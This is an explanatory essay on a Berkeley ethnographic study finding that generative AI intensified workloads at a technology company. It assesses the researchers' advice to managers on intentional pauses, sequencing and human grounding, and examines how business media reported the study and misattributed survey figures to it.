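# The Berkeley researchers' advice to managers on AI and growing workloads

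## What the Berkeley study observed

In February 2026, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in Harvard Business Review that generative AI had intensified work at an American technology company. Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in response to written prompts. Its promoters usually promise that it will lighten workloads. The Star's *AI promised to save time. Researchers find it’s doing the opposite* (2026) summarised their claim that AI would draft documents, gather information and debug code, leaving employees free for more valuable tasks. Ranganathan and Ye instead saw people use the tools to do more work, over more of the day. They advised employers to adopt an "AI practice", their term for deliberate norms and routines on when and how a workplace uses AI.

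The advice is based on a single field study, which the two researchers described as still in progress. How much a manager should trust the advice depends partly on what the researchers did and saw at the company.

### The company and the fieldwork

Ranganathan is an associate professor who studies work and technological change. The academic directory ExpertFile lists her at Haas since 2021, after six years at Stanford. VoxDev's *Aruna Ranganathan*, a profile from her Stanford years, describes research that combines field experiments and statistics with long observation and interviews. Much of the research it describes is about people in low-income occupations in developing countries. Ye is a doctoral student at Haas. Laura Counts, who interviewed Ye for the university, presents the study as Ye's, with Ranganathan as co-author.

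The researchers have not named the company, which had about 200 employees and gave them broad access to generative AI. According to The Star, it paid for subscriptions to commercially available tools and let each person decide whether to use them. The extra work therefore did not begin with an order from management.

The study ran for eight months, from April to December 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026). The researchers used ethnography, which involves observing people in their own setting over a long period, usually with interviews. They were on site two days a week and followed the company's internal communication channels, The Star reports. If they kept to that schedule throughout, they observed for roughly 70 days. Ye told Counts that she watched how people structured their days, how they moved between tasks and which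 tools they used for each. She also sat in on meetings and joined everyday conversations, where she could hear staff discuss and argue about AI.

Ye also held more than 40 interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. If she spoke to each person once, that could be a fifth of the 200-person company. The interviews were semi-structured, so she brought a set of topics but let the conversation depart from them. She asked people to walk her through their workflows and reflect on what had changed since AI arrived: what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before, how they divided their time, and how they felt at the end of the day. She says that she and Ranganathan had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI adds to work or reduces it. She noticed the pattern around effort only once she was there.

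### What "intensification" means

Work intensification means fitting more effort into working time, through a faster pace, more tasks or fewer breaks. The idea long predates generative AI. Bunner, Prem and Korunka (2018), in *How Work Intensification Relates to Organization-Level Safety Performance*, count it among the most significant changes in working life since the 1980s. They distinguish it from time pressure, which is a heavy load at a particular moment. An accountant is under time pressure in the last week of tax season, but the work is intensifying if the number of returns to prepare in an ordinary week grows every year.

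Ranganathan and Ye use the word "intensification" a little more widely. *Development of well-being after moving to telework* follows the researcher Green in distinguishing the time people spend at work from how hard they work during that time. A prompt sent between two meetings makes the working day denser, while one sent from the sofa at nine in the evening makes it longer. The Berkeley researchers count both as intensification, and *Empowerment approach or burden avoidance?* also defines the term by pace and hours together. But either can happen without the other, and a record of when people log in would pick up the evening prompt but could easily miss the denser afternoon.

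Intensification is distinct from workload creep and burnout. Workload creep is gradual growth in what a person does, until the extra work becomes the expected amount. Burnout is a possible result of chronic stress at work. The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines it by exhaustion, mental distance from or cynicism about one's job, and reduced effectiveness. The WHO classes it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. Intensification describes the demands on a person, so evidence that people are busier does not establish that they are burnt out. Ranganathan and Ye warned of burnout as a danger, and some press reports presented the warning as a finding, but no account of the study mentions a measurement of burnout.

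### Three forms of intensification

The most visible change was task expansion, in which workers took on work that others used to do or that nobody would have attempted. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering work. AI filled the gaps in their knowledge well enough to get them started. Staff found this empowering, according to ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it*, and it saved the company money. Employees absorbed work that might once have justified a new hire.

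Some of the extra work fell to engineers, who had to review and correct what their colleagues produced by "vibe coding". This means describing to an AI tool what a program should do and accepting the result with little inspection. The Star reports that ordinary code review grew into coaching and cleanup. A product manager who builds a feature without waiting for an engineer may honestly report that AI made the job faster, even if an engineer then spends the afternoon repairing it. Measuring only the product manager's time will overstate the gain.

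Work also spread into breaks and evenings. Ye told Counts that people sent prompts during lunch, before meetings, or at night when an idea came to them, because AI makes a task so easy to start and continue. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* adds the example of a worker who sends one last request before leaving the desk so that the AI can carry on alone, and suggests that a chat-like exchange hardly feels like work. Each prompt takes seconds. Together, the prompts removed natural stopping points from the day, and some employees said their time off no longer restored them as it had, according to Frank Landymore in *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI*.

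The remaining form was working on several tasks at once. People let AI run in the background while they reviewed code, drafted documents or sat in meetings. Some ran several AI agents at the same time, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Willison cites programmers who wrote code by hand while AI generated an alternative version, and others who revived long-postponed tasks because AI could handle them in the background. Workers spoke of having a "partner", but they had to keep switching attention and checking its outputs, and their open tasks accumulated. Willison recognised this from his own work. He often runs two or three projects in parallel, and after an hour or two his mental energy for the day is almost gone. He is an unusually heavy user, so his experience does not show that the pattern is common.

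The three forms probably reinforce each other. Workers who leave an agent running over lunch are tempted to check its progress, and they can more easily accept a task from another department when it takes little effort to start in the background.

### The feedback cycle

Ye described to Counts a vicious cycle in which greater capability leads to more output, more output raises expectations, and higher expectations push people to expand their work again. Suppose a designer who used to hand sketches to an engineer starts building working prototypes with AI. Soon she delivers a prototype with most of her sketches. After some months her colleagues expect one, and she feels behind when she has only a sketch to show. Her extra effort has become standard performance, which is an example of workload creep. To get ahead again, or just to keep up with others who have done the same, she takes on something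 else that AI lets her do.

The magazine article, as Landymore quotes it, gives a slightly different sequence. AI "accelerated certain tasks, which raised expectations for speed", and the higher speed made workers more reliant on AI. That reliance widened the scope of what they attempted, which increased the amount and density of their work. The added step helps explain why people would find it hard to go back to working without AI. Once workloads are set for AI-assisted speed, a person who stops using the tool for even a day falls behind.

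In this company, the rising expectations came at least partly from the workers themselves and their peers. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez writes in the Fortune report *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (2026) that employees felt an implicit pressure when they saw one another doing more. Elsewhere, the pressure has come from managers. One software professional in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) complained that "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster" and that they had assigned more work with less time to do it. The cycle can evidently start either way, but the voluntary version is harder for a manager to notice because from outside it looks like a keen and productive team.

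Ye says that, over time, constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgement and increase errors, and that a company may struggle to tell real productivity gains from a pace it cannot sustain. This is plausible, and it is the main reason she gives employers for worrying about work that their staff take on willingly. But she describes it as a possibility, and the accounts of the study contain no error rates or quality scores to show that it happened at the company.

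### Excitement in the moment, strain in retrospect

Ye was most surprised by a contrast in how people talked. When they described prompting, trying again and experimenting, they spoke of momentum and of being able to do more than before. But when they considered their work as a whole, they sometimes said they felt busier, more stretched, or less able to disconnect. One engineer had expected higher productivity to mean less work, but concluded: "you don’t work less. You just work the same amount or even more."

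Both reports can be true. In Ye's reading, a string of absorbing half-hours can add up to an exhausting month. A manager who asks staff whether they like the new tools will therefore probably hear that they do, and will learn little about their workload. Ye says the darker tone emerged "sometimes", but does not say in how many of the interviews.

### What one company can establish

Ethnography is a good way to find out how a pattern arises. An observer who spends months among colleagues can follow a task from the designer who took it on to the engineer who fixed the result, a link that a count of finished tasks would miss. The observer can also notice behaviour that people barely register as work, such as sending a prompt at lunch. The Berkeley study makes a persuasive case that people at this company did these things and gave intelligible reasons for doing them.

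The study does not show how common the pattern is elsewhere. The company was small, technical and staffed by people who took up AI by choice. Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish* doubts that a hospital receptionist or a school administrator would welcome such a workday, and raises the possibility that the sense of greater productivity was an illusion. Reports from other software workers are mixed. In *The Illusion of Relief*, Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) questioned 44 practitioners in nine organisations, who reported saving time but spending new effort on prompting, checking and correcting. The researchers could not determine whether the practitioners' total mental workload had gone up or down. In *Technostress in the Age of AI*, some participants described rising demands, while others said that AI had made their work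 easier.

Ranganathan and Ye wrote that AI tools "consistently intensified" work, but none of the accounts gives a figure for the size of the effect, such as the number of added hours or the share of staff affected.

Cause is the hardest thing to establish. The accounts mention no comparison group, such as a similar team without AI, and the description of work before AI appears to rely largely on interviewees' memories. Other things may have changed at the company in the same months. Green's list of reasons for work intensification includes technological change, but also incentive schemes, job insecurity and management that encourages staff to identify with the firm, any of which could affect a technology company of 200 people. Causation may also run partly in reverse, if the busiest employees turned to AI because they were already overloaded. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), a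 report on a 100-minute session with twelve researchers at a single organisation, acknowledges the same weakness: without a group working unaided, it could not separate the effects of AI from those of pressure or unclear roles. Eight months of observation provide much richer evidence than 100 minutes, but they do not replace a comparison group.

Katherine Kellogg of MIT Sloan, Batia Wiesenfeld and Arvind Karunakaran spent two years comparing a medical centre with a law firm. Both had given staff secure AI tools and asked them to develop uses for the whole organisation. MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026) reports that this created a lot of hidden extra work in both places. People kept going at the medical centre, which supported and rewarded the effort, but more than 80% of the experts involved at the law firm eventually dropped out. They responded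 to a growing burden by quietly withdrawing, whereas in the Berkeley cycle they would have taken on even more. The comparison is loose, since their task was to invent new tools on top of their normal jobs, but it suggests that the cycle is only one possible outcome and that employers can alter it.

Ranganathan and Ye do not appear to have followed the magazine article with a working paper or journal article. Until they do, outsiders cannot check how they chose their interviewees, how many described each form of intensification, or whether anyone at the company used AI heavily and ended up with less to do.

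## What Ranganathan and Ye advise managers to do

According to Isarta, the norms in Ranganathan and Ye's "AI practice" cover how people use AI, when they should stop, and how far their work should grow as the tools make more possible. Ye told Counts that the practice means being intentional about "the rhythm and boundaries of AI-enabled work" instead of speeding up simply because the technology allows it. It combines intentional pauses before decisions, sequencing of work into phases, and human grounding, which means protected time with colleagues. None of these restricts access to AI, and Ye says the practice is not meant to slow innovation.

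### Why they address employers

Counts raised the objection that some employers will be pleased if employees volunteer for more work. Ye accepted that this can look like the productivity AI promised, but she is concerned about whether it lasts. A company that sees people finish nine tasks where they used to finish six may start to treat nine as their normal capacity, and so promise customers earlier dates or leave a vacancy unfilled. If the pace then drops, or mistakes come to light, the company has made commitments it can't keep. According to the technology newsletter Tech Brew (2026), the magazine article also warned of sloppier work and of employees quitting. These problems hurt the employer even if it cares only about output.

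Ye's account of the cycle suggests that relying on each worker's self-control would be a weak safeguard, though she does not argue this at length. Workers notice the strain mainly in retrospect, so they would have to stop when they feel most productive. Willison has spoken to people who are losing sleep because they find "just one more prompt" irresistible. Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who set research agents to work before going on hikes and while playing with his toddler. He wrote that the sense of "potential work" gnawed at him. These are unusually keen users, and one reader of the Transformer article objected that any study of the subject at this stage will mostly find ambitious early adopters. That objection may partly apply to the staff Ye observed, who chose to use the tools.

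A worker's restraint also does nothing to slow down colleagues. Transformer compares this to smartphones, which let each person work anywhere but led everyone else to expect an answer at any hour. A 2013 paper called this the "autonomy paradox". In *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), several system administrators described a similar "two-speed culture", in which a team that doesn't use AI looks less productive even if its work is just as demanding. Some administrators judged themselves against the AI-assisted pace even when working by hand.

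An employee who decides alone to stop prompting at six o'clock risks looking slow, and the expected pace doesn't change. If the whole team stops at six, nobody falls behind by stopping. This is the best argument for a shared norm, and it would hold even if every employee had excellent self-control.

Employers, however, benefit from the extra output, at least for a time. Tech Brew tells its readers not to expect companies to slow down voluntarily. It notes that the power loom did not make weavers' lives easier, because factory owners could then demand much higher quotas. Ranganathan and Ye rely on employers to see that the long-term harm outweighs the early gains. According to Isarta, they conclude that organisations can either lead the change or let AI change them silently. But a manager who doubts the harm has little reason to act, and the study gives no figures that would persuade them.

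### Intentional pauses

Ye describes an intentional pause as a brief, structured moment before a major decision. The manager adds a fixed step to the decision meeting, in which someone has to raise a counterargument or the team has to state which of the organisation's goals the choice serves. Ye recommends this so that speed does not crowd out reflection. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the pause as time to evaluate decisions and reconsider assumptions.

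Suppose a designer uses AI to build a working prototype of a new feature in two days. Before AI, the feature might have taken an engineer two months, so the team would have had to discuss whether it was worth having. Once the prototype exists, launching it is the easy choice. During the pause, the team has the discussion it might otherwise skip.

Pauses mainly address task expansion, because they give people a chance to turn work down. But managers will miss much of it if they reserve pauses for major decisions. A product manager who tries out a little code and then keeps going, for example, has made no major decision. To catch that kind of growth, managers would need a lower threshold, which Ye does not suggest. They could, for example, call a pause whenever someone takes on a type of work that belongs to another department.

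In Ye's version of an intentional pause, people spend the time arguing about a decision, whereas ITPro describes such pauses as a way to ensure that staff have a break. An employer could introduce a counterargument before every product launch and still do nothing for an employee who works through lunch.

Ye does not say how long a pause should last. A ten-minute pause for five people takes 50 minutes of working time, which is very little before a launch that will occupy the team for months. Pausing for twenty small choices a week would take the same team nearly 17 hours in total. This limits the use of pauses for the small, frequent decisions that tend to increase workloads gradually. Pauses can also become a formality, because a counterargument from someone who has already agreed to the plan is unlikely to change anything.

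### Sequencing

Sequencing means managing the timing and order of work. Ye contrasts it with reacting to every AI output as soon as it appears. A team that sequences its work handles non-urgent updates in batches, protects time for focused work, and moves projects forward in coherent phases.

A manager might set fixed times for reviewing what AI agents have produced, such as 11:30 and 4:00, and keep 9:00 to 11:00 as a focus window in which nobody expects a reply. The team would have to agree on what counts as urgent, because exceptions will soon become the norm if every sender decides for themselves. To work in phases, the team would also have to agree, for example, to finish reviewing one feature before anyone sets an agent to work on the next.

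Batching is the most direct answer to multitasking, and it is possible because a finished output can usually wait. A draft that an agent finishes at 9:20 is just as good at 11:30, whereas a colleague with a question may be stuck until the answer comes. The worker can then stop once to review five drafts instead of stopping five times.

Sequencing could also protect evenings if the team leaves anything an agent finishes after hours until the next morning. Ye's examples of batches and focus windows do not include this rule, so a manager would need to add it.

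The main drawback of sequencing is delay. An agent that misreads its instructions at 9:00 may build on the mistake for two and a half hours before anyone looks, and the team then throws away more work than it would have after a check at 9:15. Some colleagues will also have to wait for updates they could have used earlier. A team that handles customer complaints or system failures can protect fewer hours than one that writes software to a quarterly plan. Sequencing also does little for people who use a quiet morning to start more agents. Someone who starts six before a focus window will be interrupted less but will have a longer queue of work to check afterward.

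A focus window also depends on how other people behave. An employee can mute notifications, but if a senior manager sends a message at ten and expects an answer by quarter past, most people will look. This is a practical reason for the organisation to handle sequencing.

### Human grounding

Ye uses "human grounding" to mean protecting time for check-ins, shared reflection and dialogue, so that work does not become "entirely solo and tool-mediated". A product manager who can write code with AI has less reason to talk to an engineer. Skipping the conversation saves both of them time, but the engineer would have learned from it what was coming, and the product manager might have learned that the idea was a poor one.

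This measure applies to more than one form of intensification. It can help with task expansion, because colleagues learn who has taken on what, and engineers can say how much of their week goes into repairing code that other departments produced. It may help a little with lost breaks, if the protected time gives people an hour away from prompting. It helps least with multitasking, because a weekly conversation interrupts it only briefly.

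Check-ins may be more valuable for what the manager learns from them. People tend to be enthusiastic about the tools themselves, so a manager would do better to ask what someone does now that they did not do six months ago, and what they gave up to make room for it. Ye does not prescribe questions like these, but they would prompt the kind of reflection her own interviews did.

A weekly 15-minute check-in for eight people takes two hours of working time, or roughly 100 hours a year. It adds another meeting for a team that already has too many, and staff at the company were in the habit of prompting AI during meetings. Employees may also be reluctant to tell the person who decides their pay that they can't keep up. They might speak more freely among themselves, but then the complaint may never reach anyone who can reduce the workload.

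### An invented example of a working day

In this invented example, an employee has six tasks a day, and each takes an hour without AI, for a total of 360 minutes. AI cuts each task to 40 minutes, so the six tasks take 240 minutes, which leaves 120 minutes free. The employee fills the free time with three new 40-minute tasks, and the day is back to 360 minutes.

Someone also has to check the AI's output. If checking takes ten minutes per task, nine tasks add 90 minutes, bringing the total to 450 minutes. The practitioners whom Dasanayake and colleagues questioned reported having to do this kind of checking, but the ten-minute figure is an assumption. The table shows how the total depends on the number of tasks.

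| Working day | Tasks | Minutes on tasks | Minutes on checking | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| With AI, no new tasks | 6 | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| With AI, one new task | 7 | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| With AI, three new tasks | 9 | 360 | 90 | 450 |

Ye warns employers about confusing real gains with unsustainable effort. A manager who counts finished tasks will see output rise by 50%, from six to nine, but the employee works 25% longer to achieve it. The real productivity gain is 20%, from 1 task per hour to 1.2, and the rest of the increase comes from the extra hour and a half. If the employee squeezes the 450 minutes of work into the old working hours by skipping lunch and doing two things at once, the manager won't even see a longer day.

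The three new tasks take 150 minutes, counting 40 minutes of work and ten of checking for each. An intentional pause would reduce that time only if the employee considered the tasks before accepting them and then turned some down. Three 40-minute tasks would rarely count as a major decision, so under Ye's description there would probably be no pause. If the employee did pause but still accepted all three, the pause would add perhaps ten minutes to the day.

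With sequencing, the employee could do the 90 minutes of checking in three half-hour blocks instead of nine separate interruptions. The checking would still take 90 minutes, but the employee would need less time to regain concentration, which the example has so far left out. If regaining concentration takes three minutes each time, nine interruptions add 27 minutes and three blocks add nine. Batching would therefore save 18 minutes, a small part of the 90 minutes added to the day.

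A 15-minute check-in for human grounding raises the total from 450 minutes to 465. It could shorten later days if the employee says that nine tasks are too many and the manager takes some away.

With all three measures in place and the number of tasks unchanged, the day is therefore about as long as before, or slightly longer. It may well be better, with fewer interruptions, sounder decisions and some conversation. But the measures govern the rhythm of work and do not by themselves limit its amount, which in this example depends on the number of tasks. With no new tasks, the employee would finish an hour earlier than before AI, and with one new task, ten minutes earlier. To get either result, someone has to limit the employee to six or seven tasks rather than nine.

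### What the advice leaves open

The definition of an AI practice covers how far work should expand, but Ye's examples include no rule for deciding this. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) is more direct. It recommends that employers monitor workloads and the spread of people's roles while they introduce AI, say what they will not add just because the tools are available, and set realistic performance expectations. In the invented example, those steps would apply to the three new tasks themselves. A manager could reasonably adopt them alongside Ranganathan and Ye's advice.

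Ye also does not say who would set the norms or what would happen if someone ignored them, though she speaks of organisations building a practice and teams batching their updates. This is a serious gap where the pressure comes from colleagues, as it did at the company she studied. A policy from senior management might do little to reduce that pressure. A norm the team wrote itself might work better, but the first manager who wanted an exception could undermine it.

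In *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group*, Madan, Surabiyil Bindu and colleagues (2026) describe how the five members of a University of Michigan laboratory wrote their own guidelines for using AI. The members interviewed one another about AI and agreed on recommendations over several rounds of discussion. The professor did not conduct any interviews, so that seniority would not influence the answers. Most of the recommendations concern skills, privacy and disability, not workload, and Madan and colleagues caution that they may not suit other groups. But the recommendations name particular tasks and give reasons. For instance, members might use AI to update the laboratory's website, but not to write code for analysing data if the purpose is to learn how to do the analysis. Ye's advice would need similar detail before a team could tell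 whether it was following that advice.

The researchers also don't say how a manager would know whether the practice was working. Counting finished tasks is not enough, as the invented example shows. A manager would need to know at least how many hours people worked and how long they spent checking and repairing work, preferably with figures from before the change. The checking time is likely to be missing. According to *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, the human effort behind AI-generated work remains invisible when people evaluate productivity.

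The advice's largest omission is targets, staffing and pay. In *The AI productivity paradox*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports executives saying that companies use the gains from AI to demand more output from the same employees. Batching updates would make those employees' work less frantic but wouldn't lower their quotas. Staff cuts have a similar effect. One participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* had to take over data science work after layoffs that the participant blamed on AI. Pausing to consider a new task doesn't help much if the employee can't refuse it.

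A designer who now also does part of an engineer's job may be saving the company a salary. Ye's interview and the press accounts of the advice don't cover whether the designer should earn more or get some of the saved time back. If the employer keeps the whole benefit, staff may come to see check-ins and focus windows as a way of making a heavier job bearable, which would make candid conversations about workload harder.

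Ranganathan and Ye do not appear to have tested any of the measures. No account of the study mentions that the company adopted them, or that the researchers compared teams with and without them. Ye presents the measures as things an organisation "might" do. They are sensible inferences from the problems she observed, but finding that constant switching tired people out does not prove that two review sessions a day would restore them. The researchers do not seem to have refined the advice in later interviews or talks, so managers will have to choose the thresholds, durations and limits themselves, and they may have little experience to guide them. Willison thinks that AI has upset decades of intuition about sustainable ways of working, and that finding a new balance will take time and some discipline.

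## How business media turned the advice into guidance

Managers who did not read the Harvard Business Review article got its advice secondhand, often shortened or mixed with other people's recommendations. Fortune, Entrepreneur and Tech Brew covered the study on 10 February 2026, a day after the article came out. Tech Brew saw a familiar pattern of people doing more when technology reduces the effort required. Entrepreneur's *New Alarming Study Reveals AI Is Making Us Work More, Not Less* (Small, 2026) gave the study three paragraphs. Longer treatments followed in March. The columnist Tim Harford discussed the study in the Financial Times on 4 March, and *Feeling Burned Out at Work?* (Rumage, 2026) turned it into a guide for the technology careers site Built In. In August, *AI skulle spara tid* ("AI was supposed to save time") (Jacobs, 2026) reported the study for the Swedish business site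 Dagens PS. Several searches in Swedish found no article on it in Chef, a Swedish magazine for managers.

Unusually, Harford's column, *What if AI just makes us work harder?* (2026), discusses the findings without repeating any of the three measures. The table shows what each writer took from the study and what came from elsewhere.

| Article | What came from the study | What outside voices added | What the writer added |
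|---|---|---|---|
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune | All three measures, briefly | Define AI skill by role, consult staff, protect breaks | Little |
| Small, Entrepreneur | Pauses and human connection | Nothing | A claim that burnout cancels out the gains |
| Harford, Financial Times | Findings only | Saving up prompts | Economic theory, handovers, time without AI |
| Rumage, Built In | All three measures, one by one | Clear priorities, time for judgement, impact over output | Separate tips for workers and leaders |
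| Jacobs, Dagens PS | Findings and a warning about burnout | Norwegian accounts of rising demands | The phrase "burnout factories", credited to the researchers |

### What happened to the three measures

The advice about the intentional pause changed the most. Ye described the pause to the university as a fixed step before a major decision, such as hearing a counterargument. Rumage tells readers to take regular breaks, then quotes the magazine article on their purpose: to "assess alignment, reconsider assumptions or absorb information." The quotation suggests that the researchers meant something slightly broader by the pause than Ye's interview conveys, since people can absorb information without having a decision to make. But all three activities are still work, and a team that takes "breaks" to mean rest might stop for ten minutes and then launch a feature without hearing a counterargument.

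Rumage's version of sequencing has workers hold non-urgent notifications until a natural break in their work. That would have been difficult at the company Ye observed, where prompting had filled those breaks. Review times set in advance would be easier to keep. Small's item in Entrepreneur doesn't mention multitasking or sequencing, which is the measure that deals with multitasking most directly.

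*Study*, a German technology news report from heise online, turns the advice into a recommendation that companies establish "clear rules". Rules are easier to write down and enforce than norms. But many employers already have rules about which AI tools staff may use and what data they may enter. A manager could take the recommendation as a call for more rules of this kind, which would not change the amount of work.

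Rumage also presents the AI practice as a responsibility of individuals as well as companies. The guide ends with questions and answers on how workers can prevent burnout by taking frequent breaks from chatbots, connecting with colleagues and batching notifications. These steps have the advantage that employees can take them without anyone's permission, but colleagues who keep prompting will still set the pace of work.

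### Advice from outside experts

Fortune follows the researchers' recommendations with those of Josh Cardoz, chief creative and learning officer at Sponge, who advises organisations on preparing their staff for AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes his advice clearly, but it appears under the same heading as theirs, about overcoming "AI overload", so a hurried reader could take it for part of the study. Cardoz says change has to start with leaders, who should define what "AI fluency", or skilled use of AI, means in each role and encourage employees' input on AI strategy. He also warns them not to sacrifice quality in the push for adoption.

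Defining skill by role could either limit task expansion or speed it up. A company might decide that designers should be able to build a rough prototype with AI but leave production code to engineers, which gives designers a reason to stop. Listing everything its most enthusiastic designers have learned to do would instead turn their voluntary extra work into a job requirement. Consulting staff would help avoid this, provided managers also ask the engineers, who know how much repair work the prototypes cause.

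Cardoz also thinks that companies should "uplift" the workers who already make the most of AI. But publicly praising the most productive would probably add to the pressure that people in the Berkeley study felt when they saw colleagues doing more. Katherine Loranger, chief people officer at Safeguard Global, told Rumage that companies should protect their "go-getters", because they are the most likely to step outside their normal role to get a job done. Cardoz seems mainly concerned with helping anxious employees adopt AI, but the staff Ye observed had adopted it eagerly, so Loranger's advice fits them better.

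Fortune's advice on breaks comes from Rebecca Silverstein, a clinical social worker and programme director at Elevate Point in Brooklyn. She said that people who fill every part of the day with tasks give up relationships that matter as much to their working life as the work does. She added that they need breaks, during the day or after it, to recharge and work effectively. Her advice applies more directly than Ye's pause to someone who sends prompts over lunch. Fortune cites no research for this general professional view.

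The experts in Rumage's guide address the amount of work more directly than the three measures do. Sara Gutierrez, chief science officer at the talent assessment company SHL, suggests that managers evaluate people by their impact rather than by how many reports they complete, since nobody may read the reports. In the invented example of an employee who goes from six tasks a day to nine, a manager following her advice would ask what the three new tasks achieved before counting them as a gain. If they achieved little, the employee could drop them and get back 150 minutes. But impact is harder to judge than output, because a report may take months to influence anything and several people may share the credit.

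Sharon Gai, who has written a book on using AI to do more with less, told Rumage that friction used to protect employees, because they had a good reason to leave a task outside their job alone if it was difficult. Now that AI makes such tasks look easy, she suggests that workers ask which judgement, taste or decisions only they can provide, and concentrate on those. This gives people a test for turning work down, which Ye's examples lack. The test probably suits senior staff best, since a junior employee may not yet offer anything unique and would learn less by refusing unfamiliar tasks.

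Gutierrez also argues that AI removes time people once had for reflection, and that leaders should expect staff to take it back. Rumage cites a study to support the case for human judgement, in which the best AI model could automate fewer than 5% of the real projects it was given. Advice that depends on such a figure will date quickly as models improve, but the advice about priorities should last longer, because people will be tempted to take on even more work as AI becomes more capable.

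### Saving up prompts

Harford passes on a habit of Todd Brown, a performance consultant and managing partner of Next Action Associates. Brown has long kept a list of points for each colleague or important client, which he raises face to face instead of sending an email whenever something occurs to him. He now keeps a similar list of prompt ideas for ChatGPT. Harford admits this may sound odd, since a chatbot is always available, but he sees value in planning ahead and blocking out time without AI.

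Brown groups his prompts, while sequencing, as Ye describes it, groups AI's output. Brown's habit therefore covers prompts sent at lunch or at nine in the evening, which Ye's examples do not. Someone who thinks of a question over dinner can write it down without producing anything to check, and by morning it may not seem worth asking. But a long list of unsent prompts could become a burden too. Harford warns that earlier digital tools gave people more tasks to feel guilty about not doing. Harford presents Brown's practice as a sensible idea but gives no evidence of its results.

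His account of why people keep working raises a harder problem for managers. He imagines a freelance programmer who can now do ten hours' work in two. Suppose she earns $500 for that work. Before AI, an hour off cost her $50, and now it costs her $250. She can better afford to stop (the income effect), but each hour off costs her more (the substitution effect). Economists can't tell from theory alone which effect will be stronger. If she also expects the price of code to collapse once everyone has the same tools, she has a reason to sell as much as she can now.

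Salaried programmers face a different incentive. If a company may be about to dismiss nine in ten of them and keep the rest to manage AI agents, as Harford supposes, each has good reason to outproduce the others. The Berkeley researchers wrote mostly about people who did more because AI made it feel possible and rewarding. Someone who does more out of fear for their job will gain little from a focus window and is unlikely to say at a check-in that the workload is too high. A manager who suspects this motive would do better to tell staff what the company plans for their jobs.

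Harford himself proposes designing work so that people can hand it over. He borrows the term "greedy jobs" from the economist Claudia Goldin, who uses it for roles, such as those in corporate law, that disproportionately reward long hours and constant availability. She contrasts them with well-paid work in pharmacy or primary care, where a professional can work a limited shift and then pass the work to an equally qualified colleague. Harford thinks AI agents could help with such handovers. A programmer leaving at five might give a colleague the tasks still running, with a note on what needs checking. This requires more of an employer than batching does, because at least two people must know the same work, and a company that uses AI to avoid hiring is moving away from that.

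### Figures from a different survey

Some writers have attributed statistics to the Berkeley study that it did not produce. The blog post *Berkeley Study Finds AI Increases Employee Workload Instead of Reducing It* (2026) lists four percentages as findings and names Harvard Business Review as the source. All four match figures in DHR Global's *Workforce Trends Report 2026* (2025), but the meanings differ. DHR Global, an executive search and leadership consulting firm, released the survey on 18 November 2025, almost twelve weeks before the Harvard Business Review article appeared.

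| Figure | The blog post's version | What DHR Global reported |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | Employees whose workload rose because of AI | Workers with at least some burnout, from any cause |
| 62% | Mid-level staff with burnout | Associates who said burnout reduced their engagement |
| 61% | Entry-level staff with burnout | Entry-level staff who said burnout reduced their engagement |
| 38% | Managers with burnout | Top executives who said burnout reduced their engagement |

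DHR Global surveyed 1,500 desk-based workers aged 21 or older, all proficient in English, 500 each in North America, Europe and Asia. The survey covered workplace culture, engagement, burnout, AI and returning to the office. The top causes of burnout were overwhelming workloads (48%) and too many working hours (40%), followed by difficulty balancing work with family life, lack of recognition and boredom. AI is not among the five causes in the report.

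The 83% also includes workers with mild burnout. Moderate to extreme burnout was highest in retail, at 62%, so at least 21% of the whole sample must have had only a mild form. The overall rate had barely risen from 82% a year earlier.

When DHR Global asked about generative AI separately, 55% said the tools increased their engagement at work and 13% said they reduced it. The blog post thus uses a survey in which most people reported a benefit from AI as evidence that AI overloads them. AI may still have caused some of the overwhelming workloads, but the published results don't show which ones. They also don't include the number of respondents at each job level, so the figure for executives may be based on a small group.

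These changes matter because a manager who believes that AI has increased the workload of five in six employees might reasonably restrict its use. The improvements DHR Global's respondents most often wanted from their employers were instead more recognition for high-impact work and a more manageable workload with better resourcing, each chosen by 37%. An employer can offer more recognition without changing how anyone uses AI.

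In the survey, 48% of managers said that burnout reduced their engagement. The blog post puts them at 38%, which is the executives' figure. The gap between managers and associates was therefore 14 percentage points, not 24. The mistake would lead managers to underestimate how many of their peers feel worn out.

A forum post, tianpan.co's *UC Berkeley Study*, describes the 62% as having "unsustainable workloads" and claims in its title that AI power users are burning out first. No account of the Berkeley study mentions a comparison between heavy and light users. A manager who accepted the claim would monitor the enthusiasts and could overlook the engineers who spend their afternoons repairing the enthusiasts' code. IndustryWeek's *DHR Global* reported the survey accurately, giving the 83% with its actual causes.

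### Mistakes about the study itself

Small and Jacobs both write that the researchers followed 200 employees, but that was the size of the company. Ye held a little over 40 interviews. The larger number makes the study sound like a survey of the whole staff, which gives a manager too much confidence that most employees had the same experience.

The Romanian site itmania.ro errs in the other direction, describing a company of about twenty employees. It also reports more than forty interviews, or about two per person, so the writer probably left out a zero. The head of a large company could dismiss a study of twenty people, while the owner of a very small one might adopt batches and project phases that a team in one room doesn't need. The article also quotes an online commenter who said their team's expectations and stress had tripled while productivity rose by perhaps 10%, and who blamed pressure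 from management. At the company Ye studied, the extra work began without such pressure. A manager who confuses the two cases may think it is enough to stop pushing staff.

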